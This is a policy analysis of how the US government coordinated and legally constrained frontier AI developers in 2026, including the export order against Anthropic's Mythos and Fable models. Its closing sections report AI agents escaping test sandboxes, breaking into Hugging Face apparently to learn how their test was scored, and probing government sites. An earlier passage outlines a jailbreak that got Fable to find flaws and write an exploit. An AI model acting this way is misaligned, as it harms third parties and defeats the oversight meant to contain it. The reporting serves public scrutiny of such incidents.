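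The order's stated purpose for choosing trusted partners is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order sets no eligibility criteria. A bank that wants early access to a model cannot find out how to qualify. It was also unclear in August whether foreign governments could be partners.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. The Center for American Progress imagined officials giving one political party early access before an election and denying it to the other. Neither described an actual case, but if a chosen partner's competitor suspected favouritism, it would have no rule to cite.

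Officials might reply that a public list of partners would tell attackers which organisations had powerful tools, or which were still waiting for them. OpenAI also declined to name the companies that received Astra early. The risk of attack is a reason to withhold partners' names, but not the criteria for selecting them. Liu proposed that NIST publish criteria based on an organisation's function, after consulting the NSA and CISA. For example, companies might qualify if they maintain widely used operating systems and have a team that can fix flaws quickly. A rejected applicant could then at least ask which requirement it had failed.

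### Biological risk

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model whose only dangerous capabilities were in biology. The Congressional Research Service warned more generally that narrow criteria for covered models could leave gaps.

There are reasonable replies to this. Mythos had shown that the cyber danger was immediate, and Trump's order dealt with it. The most capable general-purpose models tend to be good at both hacking and biology, so a cyber threshold may catch most of them anyway. TRAINS also covers biology, and the institute can test for biological risks under its agreements with developers.

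These replies do not cover specialised models, such as one trained mainly on genetic data, which might be poor at hacking but useful to someone altering a virus. Even if a general-purpose model meets a cyber threshold, nothing in the order requires the reviewers to test it for biological risks. The framework reportedly refers to national-security risks, which may include biological ones, but its undefined terms make it hard to tell.

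Extending the order to biology would require changing who designs the tests and which trusted partners get early access. The NSA has no special expertise in viruses, so NIH, the Energy Department and Homeland Security would need a larger part in the design. A hospital can use a hacking model to find and fix holes in its network, but it cannot fix its patients' vulnerability to a virus in the same way. Early access might instead go to vaccine researchers or to companies that make DNA to order and need to screen out dangerous requests.

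### The condition of CISA

The order requires CISA to help design the benchmark, issue directives on defending civilian federal networks, and help agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools. Where appropriate, those tools may include covered frontier models. A rural hospital probably cannot employ its own specialists to use such a model, as a large bank can, so it depends much more on CISA's help.

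CISA is in poor shape for this work. A Cybersecurity Dive article republished by TechCentral.ie described two years of layoffs, resignations, frozen programmes, reduced services and political attacks. Many infrastructure operators that used to work with the agency no longer trust it for guidance or assistance. The White House also appeared to be sidelining it in an important AI security initiative. Operators that do not trust CISA may be slow to act on its warnings about flaws found by a new model, and would then gain little from the weeks between the partners' access and the public release.

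CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since the Biden administration ended. Trump's first nominee withdrew in April 2026 after waiting more than a year. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer of the data company Palantir. LoSapio has long experience as an engineer but little in management and apparently none in government. It was unclear whether the Senate would vote on him before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Many Democrats have criticised Palantir's surveillance work. Nick Andersen, the acting director since February, has generally earned respect from both parties, and some experts think he could stay for the rest of Trump's term.

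## White House coordination: OSTP and the National Security Council

The June order put the Treasury, the Defense Department and Homeland Security jointly in charge of cyber testing, and none of the three can overrule the others. If they disagree, the White House has to settle the matter, mainly through the NSC. OSTP advises the president on the science and tries to stop the departments' research programmes from duplicating or undermining each other.

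### What the founding statutes provide

Congress created OSTP in the *National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976*. The director's main task is to advise on the scientific and technical side of problems that need attention at the highest level. Congress listed national security among these, along with the economy, health and the environment. The director also helps the White House budget office review research spending and helps the president coordinate research across the departments.

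People who want to promote a technology and people who want to restrain it can both find support in the act. Congress asked the director to identify regulations that may interfere with desirable innovation, but also declared that the government should "minimize foreseeable injurious consequences" of technology. Congress wanted presidents to have "independent, expert judgment" on these questions, but the president chooses the director, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss the director at any time.

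Congress established the NSC in 1947 to help the armed forces and the civilian departments cooperate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council*. The first function listed in the U.S. Code's section on the *National Security Council* is to advise the president on "the integration of domestic, foreign, and military policies relating to the national security". In practice, the NSC tries to get departments with different aims to agree on a position. If they can't, it sets out their disagreement for the president to resolve.

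By law, the members of the National Security Council are the president, the vice president, the secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Energy, and the head of the White House pandemic office. In January 2025 Trump added the Attorney General, the Interior Secretary, his chief of staff and his national security adviser. The Commerce Secretary and the OSTP director are not members, although the Commerce Department houses the federal institute and controls exports. The national security adviser can invite either to a meeting.

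Neither OSTP nor the NSC tests AI models or regulates the companies that make them. The nearest thing to a regulator is the Committee on National Security Systems, which an NSC staff member chairs. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reported that this committee can set binding security requirements for the government's national security systems, which include its classified networks. A company that wants to sell AI for those networks must consider the requirements, but they do not apply to products it sells to the public.

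### From working group to president

Trump set out the NSC's procedure on his first day back in office, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025). If Britain asked for early access to an unreleased American model that finds flaws in power-station software, granting it would help Britain repair its grid, but giving more people the model would also make it more likely that a hostile government obtains it.

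The request would usually go first to a policy coordination committee, where officials at about the rank of assistant secretary do the everyday work. A member of the NSC staff chairs the committee, chooses which agencies to invite and can set up a smaller working group of specialists. The federal institute's testers could tell this group how reliably the model finds flaws, and the NSA could say which foreign intelligence services would want it. The State Department might want to help an ally, while the Energy Department might want American power companies to make their repairs first. The committee would turn these views into written options.

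Next, the options go to the Deputies Committee, which the deputy national security adviser chairs. The second-ranking officials of State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice and Energy normally attend, and their Homeland Security counterpart joins them when the subject is homeland security. The committee checks that the analysis is sound and that the options are ready for a decision, and later monitors how the departments carry out that decision.

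Cabinet secretaries then discuss the options in the Principals Committee. They reach consensus only if every voting official present either supports the same option or formally abstains. If State, the Treasury and Defense want to give Britain the model but Energy votes against it, the question goes to the full council. The principals also vote on whether the president needs to consider the matter, and a single objection sends it to the council. The Director of National Intelligence, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give advice but have no vote.

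The president chairs the National Security Council and makes the final decision. A department with the necessary legal power then has to carry it out. For example, if an AI model needed an export licence, the Commerce Department would issue or refuse it.

The NSC's procedure protects officials who disagree. Its staff must report dissenting views to the president "with accuracy and fidelity", and an official who thinks the minutes are wrong has three working days to object. But the national security adviser decides who attends and what is on the agenda. The federal institute's findings reach the president through the NSC only if somebody invites the Commerce Department or passes them on.

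The White House does not seem to have followed this procedure when it responded to Anthropic's Mythos. Transformer, citing Politico, listed the officials in the early discussions, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Lutnick, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, the White House staff secretary and a deputy chief of staff. Neither the national security adviser nor Kratsios of OSTP was on the list. The list may be incomplete, and the NSC may have met without reporters hearing of it.

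Chris Fall, the institute's director at the time, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. According to Transformer, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access to its models. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for terms friendlier to industry. An informal contest like this can still produce a good decision, but nobody has to record who disagreed or whether the testers' findings reached the president.

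### How four documents divided the work

Biden and Trump issued four main documents between 2023 and 2026 that assigned federal work on AI and national security. The table lists the most relevant tasks in each.

| Document | OSTP or its director | NSC or its head | Federal institute | Security agencies | Latest known status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | Drafting a memorandum on AI and national security | Not named; NIST to write testing guidance | Energy: tools for testing nuclear, biological and chemical risks; Homeland Security: study of the same risks | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
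| National Security Memorandum-25, October 2024 | Guidance on computer-based biology and chemistry, with NSC staff | Receiving the institute's test results | Main contact for developers; voluntary tests before release | NSA: classified cyber tests; Energy: nuclear tests | Rescinded June 5, 2026 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Survey of federal rules that hinder AI | Location checks on AI chips, with Commerce and OSTP | Lead on testing frontier models for security risks; study of Chinese models | Intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Current policy, but not a legal order |
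| National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, June 2026 | Plan for computing power; review of testing methods | Review of a joint security strategy | Not named | NSA, intelligence director and Defense: testing methods and work with companies | In force |

Biden's 2023 order gave tasks to dozens of agencies and set up a White House AI Council, under the deputy chief of staff for policy, to coordinate them. It also required developers to report on their most powerful models. The order did not mention the federal institute, which the administration announced two days later. After revoking the order, Trump told the three advisers drafting his AI plan to review everything agencies had done under it, according to the text in chapter 119 of title 15 of the U.S. Code.

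The memorandum of October 24, 2024 gave the testers their clearest instructions. The NSA was to test models' hacking abilities in classified settings, and the Energy Department was to test for nuclear risks. The federal institute was to be the main contact for developers, and had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It had to share its findings with the national security adviser, which gave it a defined route into the NSC. The institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce less than four weeks after the memorandum.

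The memorandum also covered how the government itself uses AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, noted in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that Biden's text had stressed human rights, civil rights and privacy.

Trump revoked the 2023 order but left the 2024 memorandum in force until June 5, 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House called Biden's memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for making the military depend on single suppliers.

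Trump addressed the new memorandum to 15 officials, including the Treasury Secretary and the head of the federal personnel office, but not the Commerce Secretary. The memorandum therefore does not replace the institute's route to the national security adviser. The Defense Department, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence had until October 3 to submit standard testing methods to the president's science adviser, who is also the OSTP director, and to the National Cyber Director.

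The NSA's AI Security Center, working with the Departments of Energy and Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, must also form partnerships with willing companies. These may include simulated attacks on AI systems, help with vetting staff and technical support for data centres. Some of this resembles the institute's work, so a developer could have to explain the same weakness to two government teams. The memorandum tells agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry only "when practicable".

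The memorandum also gave Kratsios and the budget director 90 days to plan how the security agencies would get enough computing power, including a range for testing AI if Congress pays for it. It requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policy. One such policy is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on, so a developer that objects to some military uses of its model could lose government business. Kratsios and the national security adviser receive a report whenever an agency makes an exception to the contract rule.

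Of the two current documents, only the AI Action Plan gives the institute a leading role. It recommends that the institute lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks, with help from agencies that know about weapons and hacking. In a later 2025 order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, the president said the administration was implementing the plan, and the White House still listed it among his achievements in June 2026. But a plan does not bind departments as an order does. If the NSA declined to help the institute build a test, the institute could cite only a recommendation, not a presidential instruction.

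### Fewer staff and changing advisers

The NSC that would have to settle such a dispute is much smaller than it was under Biden, when it had more than 300 people, according to press reports from May 2025. It had already shrunk to less than half that size when the Trump administration put more than 100 staff on leave that month, aiming to keep only a few dozen. In April the administration had dismissed the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Trump also removed his national security adviser, Mike Waltz, and made Secretary of State Marco Rubio the acting adviser.

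The NSC needs enough staff to chair its policy coordination committees. A smaller staff may still suit a president who distrusts long meetings, and departments have often complained that the NSC interferes in their work. In spring 2025 the Institute for Global Affairs' *Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council?* noted that nobody had been appointed to the global health directorate, one of the teams that would ordinarily help judge whether an AI model could help someone start an epidemic. Health officials elsewhere in government can explain the biology but have no authority to call other departments to an NSC meeting.

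Trump created a separate post for AI at the start of his term and gave it to David Sacks, a venture capitalist. Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary role that allows people to keep private jobs. Sriram Krishnan, another investor, became senior policy adviser on AI. AP observed that their expertise was in technology investment, not in evaluating models. Both stepped down in 2026. Sacks moved to Trump's technology advisory council but evidently kept some influence, since Transformer listed him among the people who shaped the decision on Mythos and Fable.

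The National Cyber Director has a firmer legal position than an AI adviser because Congress created the office, in the annual defence bill that became law in January 2021. Cairncross, the current director, cannot order companies to fix their models. Under the June order on AI and cybersecurity, White House budget officials had to work with him and CISA to see whether existing federal grants could pay for AI tools that detect software flaws. By October he and Kratsios were also helping to manage the federal institute at Lutnick's invitation.

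### The Super Intelligence Force

By October 2026, the work of coordinating AI policy was spread among Kratsios, Cairncross, the NSC and several people without a formal AI role. Trump then announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the whole federal effort. Its head, Jay Clayton, had become Director of National Intelligence in August.

Trump named three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent would also take part. None of these members comes from OSTP, NIST or the federal institute.

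The backgrounds of the Force's four leaders, as described in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, suggest that it will need technical advice from others. All four trained as lawyers. Clayton also has an engineering degree and once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, Michael was an executive at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They know about regulation, business and recruitment, which a coordinator needs, but they will need technical experts to tell them whether a test result is reliable.

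Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* relays the Wall Street Journal's description of the Force's charter. The Force is to examine AI risks and how companies and agencies now report breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to recommend how the government could respond better "under existing authorities". If the members read that phrase strictly, they will not propose a new legal duty for developers to report incidents, even if they find that voluntary reporting has failed.

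Trump also wants the Force to handle the government's contacts with consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force reports to Trump and Wiles. Clayton has no vote in the NSC's committees, so the Force gives him a way to bring an AI question to the president without going through them. It is unclear whether he must first seek the agreement of the departments that do vote, or how his job differs from that of Kratsios, whom Congress made responsible for advising the president on technology.

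Other departments have begun to organise themselves around the Force. The Justice Department set up its own task force on October 13 and announced it on November 5. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group and will try to stop federal prosecutors from pursuing overlapping AI cases. Its members include representatives from the FBI and the department's National Security Division.

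Trump had formally established the Force by November 8, and its report is due in February 2027. His council of science and technology advisers is preparing the separate report on AI risks. Neither body appears to have published any findings by early December. The council's report could draw on more technical knowledge than the Force's, but Sacks sits on the council and spent more than a year shaping the policy it will assess. The council could address this by publishing members' financial interests and any dissenting opinions with the report.

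According to ANI's *Trump forms Super Intelligence Force to cement US dominance in next-gen AI*, Kratsios had until November 28 to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence." The White House does not appear to have published one.

### Control from the White House or a standing staff

Speed is a good reason to let the White House decide. If a model is days from release and can break into banks, the Treasury will worry about the banks, the NSA may want to use the model, and Commerce may want to protect American sales. A department can block another's plan by refusing to cooperate, but it cannot refuse the president for long. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in about two months, while NIST has left its guidance on misuse in draft since January 2025.

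The framework also shows a risk of moving this fast, since it left companies unsure how to take part. NIST's slower process would have let them ask before the text was final.

Voters can also judge a single decision more easily, because they know which president made it. But the Mythos episode suggests that moving a decision to the White House does not always produce a clear position. Bessent, Wiles, Baasch and Sacks were all close to the president and wanted different things. The NSC's procedure is meant to turn such disagreements into a set of options and a record, but it works only if officials use it.

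A permanent agency staff retains more knowledge of past work than OSTP or the NSC. Both offices borrow many of their people from other agencies, usually for a year or two, and a new president replaces most of the senior ones. A departing president's NSC papers go to the National Archives, so the next team can start without most of them. At the federal institute, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, has led work on AI safety since 2024, under two presidents and through repeated changes of director. Someone in his position can remember why an earlier test gave a misleading result. That knowledge lasts only while such people stay, and the institute has also lost staff.

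Standing experts may also be better protected from lobbying, though this is less obvious. The lobbying firm BGR reported in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some industry officials had wanted to cut the 90-day review in the rejected May draft to 14 days. The final review period of 30 days may be a reasonable compromise, but pressure from industry and from Sacks apparently helped remove two months of possible testing. By contrast, a company that wants to change a NIST draft usually has to send comments that its competitors and critics can read.

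The institute faces pressure from industry too. Its staff may hesitate to offend a company that could cut off access to unreleased models or offer them their next job. A statute could reduce this pressure by making access compulsory. Rules on moving between government and industry could also help, though strict ones would make recruitment harder.

Outsiders can also examine a department's work more easily than the NSC's. A federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the NSC is not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so journalists cannot use the act to request its papers. They can request the institute's papers, although officials may withhold classified material and trade secrets. If the institute's senior officials move to the White House, some of their work may become harder to obtain, depending on which office employs them.

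The president can keep the final decision and still rely on a standing staff for the facts. Trump could add the Commerce Secretary to the NSC's regular members and require the institute to submit a written finding before any decision about a particular model. The NSC staff would have to give the president that finding unaltered and record whether he followed it. He could make these changes by memorandum, without waiting for Congress.

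## Legal powers over developers and their use in 2026

No federal statute lets an official keep a frontier model off the market because it is dangerous, and Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing. An official who wants to stop or slow a release has to use a power that Congress created for another purpose, such as equipping the army or keeping weapons technology away from hostile states.

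| Power | What triggers it | Who decides | Use against an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | A need for supplies or information for national defence | The president, or a department acting for him | Can require information, but gives no clear power to block a release |
| Export controls | Sending a controlled item abroad, or releasing it to a foreign national | Commerce Department | Strong for copies of the model, doubtful for its use over the internet |
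| Procurement | A sale to the government | The agency that is buying | Only where the developer has agreed to it in a contract |
| Consumer protection | A deceptive claim or an unfair practice | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then the courts | Can require information, but there are no customers to protect yet |
| Criminal law | A crime committed with the required intent | Prosecutors, then the courts | None until somebody commits a crime with the model |

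### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. The president can use it to put military orders ahead of a company's other work and to collect information about industries that national defence depends on. President Biden relied on the second power in his 2023 order on AI. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They also had to report the model's safety test results and how they protected its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

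A developer with 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the main threshold in about 29 days. The duty also covered planned training, so officials could have heard about a frontier model months before its release.

Operations are easy to count but only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer. The duty also gave officials a warning but no power to act on it. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the duty. The revocation did not change the act, so a president could restore the duty by order. Companies might then argue in court that Congress wrote the act to secure supplies, not to supervise software. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress periodically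 renews them.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technical information companies need a licence to export. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation, would have extended this requirement to the weights of advanced models, but BIS rescinded it in May 2025.

BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A company can need a licence even if nothing leaves the country, because under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home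 country.

Export controls suit model weights well. A foreign government that obtained the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the US government could require a licence before launch, since the weights already exist by then. But customers of a closed model use it over the internet and never receive the weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. Rozenshtein pointed out that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend controls to some remote use. A control on weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, perhaps including the people needed to fix the model.

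The weights of open-weight models do go abroad, but the regulations exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely, so a letter would probably have to arrive before publication to have any effect.

### Contracts, consumer law and criminal law

A government agency can require testing before it buys, or refuse to buy. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, told clients of the law firm Skadden that companies that stay out of the voluntary framework may find it harder to win contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. The Pentagon went further in early 2026, when it tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein called this legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in court in June.

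The FTC can act against deceptive claims and unfair practices. If a developer falsely advertised that outside experts had tested a model, the commission could sue before anyone was hurt. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. This is hard to show for an unreleased model. But the commission can order companies to answer written questions about their business even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It could use this power to ask every frontier developer about its unreleased models, which would recover some of the information the government lost access to when Biden's reporting duty ended.

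Criminal law applies to what people do with a model, so training or releasing one is not a crime merely because it could help a thief. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Someone who uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's network clearly has that intent, but a developer whose agent escapes from a test may not, and prosecutors cannot charge the agent itself.

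### The order against Mythos and Fable

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK institute, private testers and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, wrote that the government had reviewed and "cleared" the model. The government did review it, but no official had the legal power to clear it.

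At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick that immediately required it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed Commerce sent the letter, and Bloomberg published the text on June 16. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

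Officials have said little on the record about why they acted. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, testified to a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

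Anthropic gave a fuller explanation on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), tracing the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

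Other accounts are harder to check. David Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, claimed that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An unnamed official told Axios much the same, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Another explanation is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that this explanation rested on a single source and that Anthropic denied anyone had raised the concern. At least one security researcher who saw Amazon's work thought it was ordinary defensive research, not a jailbreak.

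### What the federal institute found

Anthropic wrote that the institute's researchers had tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The institute does not appear to have published its own assessment, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting a favourable one. When a member of the House committee asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that assessing models was the institute's job.

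Both men's employers may be telling the truth. The testers might have thought the safeguards strong overall and still considered Amazon's discovery serious, or Lutnick might have acted against their advice. Transformer reported that Chris Fall, then the institute's director, had been briefed on the model's technical capabilities. A short public summary of the finding would have shown whether the decision followed from it.

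Anthropic's best evidence comes from giving the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. It found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small model Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit. If that is right, Fable gave attackers no uplift over other models on these tasks, so they lost no ability to do them when it went offline. But a method that unlocks a harmless ability might later unlock a dangerous one, and officials who had only just heard of it could not be sure that it wouldn't.

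The company conceded that developers and governments have no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun to draft one based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
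- How easily can somebody else find or obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two questions. It might score higher on the third, because it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Lutnick had no such scale in June, so neither his supporters nor his critics can point to a threshold that the jailbreak met or missed.

### Whether the order was lawful

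Lutnick cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the regulation fit the order poorly, since the order covered foreign nationals from every country and identified no military-intelligence use.

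The bigger difficulty is that an exchange counts as a deemed export only if it releases technology or source code to the foreigner. Somebody who asks Fable a question never sees its weights or code, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so the department could argue that access to the answers amounts to access to the technology. The Harvard essay replied that the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes, with a lot of effort, work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggested instead that a model's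 answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. That could justify blocking certain answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the two models as a whole.

Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with no live dispute. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The department's authority over access to a closed model therefore remains uncertain, but it was enough to make Anthropic comply within hours.

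### How Anthropic got its models back

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and extended this to their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those organisations, as quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing it, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

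Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. DW, relaying Reuters, reported that Lutnick had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to terms that included proactively detecting and addressing security problems. The company publicly promised to give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government tests. Those promises increase the government's access, but they apply to only one developer and depend on its continued cooperation.

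Kessler testified that an "is informed" letter does not need approval from State, Defense or Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, and that this one had no interagency review. The government lacked coordination because no procedure required Lutnick to consult the institute's testers or the NSA before he acted. In an August letter on access to AI models (US Senate, 2026), senators raised concerns about the process, its transparency and its strategic effect.

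### The delay of GPT-5.6

The limited launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26 involved no known legal order. OpenAI publicly disclosed that the government had asked it to limit the launch, so the request is not in much doubt. The company also said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and had given officials the names of its first partners.

The details come mostly from anonymous sources. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, reported that there were about 20 partners. The Next Web (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials were approving access customer by customer. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, cited a report by The Information that the request followed concerns in the Office of the National Cyber Director and OSTP, and was meant to give intelligence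 agencies time to find threats before hostile governments could use the models.

The evidence for the approval is weaker still, because Axios relied on one person familiar with the matter and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*). The federal institute ran further tests while OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to the same Axios report, as relayed in Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. OpenAI released the models on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch.

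If Axios was right, this review went better than the one in June, because the developer and the testers were in the same city while the decision was still pending, and nobody had to switch off a product that customers already relied on. Transformer nevertheless considered the institute peripheral to the decision, which is possible even if it ran all the tests. It is also unclear what OpenAI had to prove, since neither the company nor the government published a standard for the wider release.

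### The agent breaches

In July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability escaped their supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed it on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on July 20, four days after the disclosure. It is unclear when OpenAI first told a federal agency.

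No general federal duty to report seems to have applied to OpenAI. A 2022 statute provides for critical-infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but that duty falls on the organisation attacked and depends on a CISA regulation. Listed companies must tell investors about a serious breach of their own systems, but OpenAI was not listed. Even Biden's reporting duty, which covered training, security and test results, would not clearly have helped. A company might have mentioned the escape in a report on its tests, but perhaps months later.

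OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites during the summer. The company disclosed this in late September and paused training of its latest models hours later, the Associated Press reported. It is unclear when OpenAI noticed the probing or whether the agencies knew about it before the disclosure. Federal agencies must report security incidents on their own systems to CISA, and major ones to Congress. But they cannot report an intruder they do not notice, and an unsuccessful probe may not count as an incident. The developer holds the records of what its agents did but has no matching duty to report.

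On July 30 Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Foreign developers are even harder to reach with American law. Khanna wrote to Lutnick that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment in August. He quoted a joint July evaluation by the American and British institutes, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. An American reporting law could cover a company that ran the test in the United States, but would be difficult to enforce against a developer in Beijing.

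### What federal bodies did about the breaches

OpenAI itself decided on the pauses in training that followed, and no federal agency is known to have ordered one. Prosecutors would have trouble using the hacking statute because the agents acted "without any instructions to take those actions", according to the US Senate letter. A victim could still sue the developer for negligence, which does not require intent.

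The senators wrote in August that the government could not be passive as these capabilities emerged. In September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. A Senate committee can subpoena documents and witnesses and publish what it learns, but it cannot fine a company or make it change how it tests agents.

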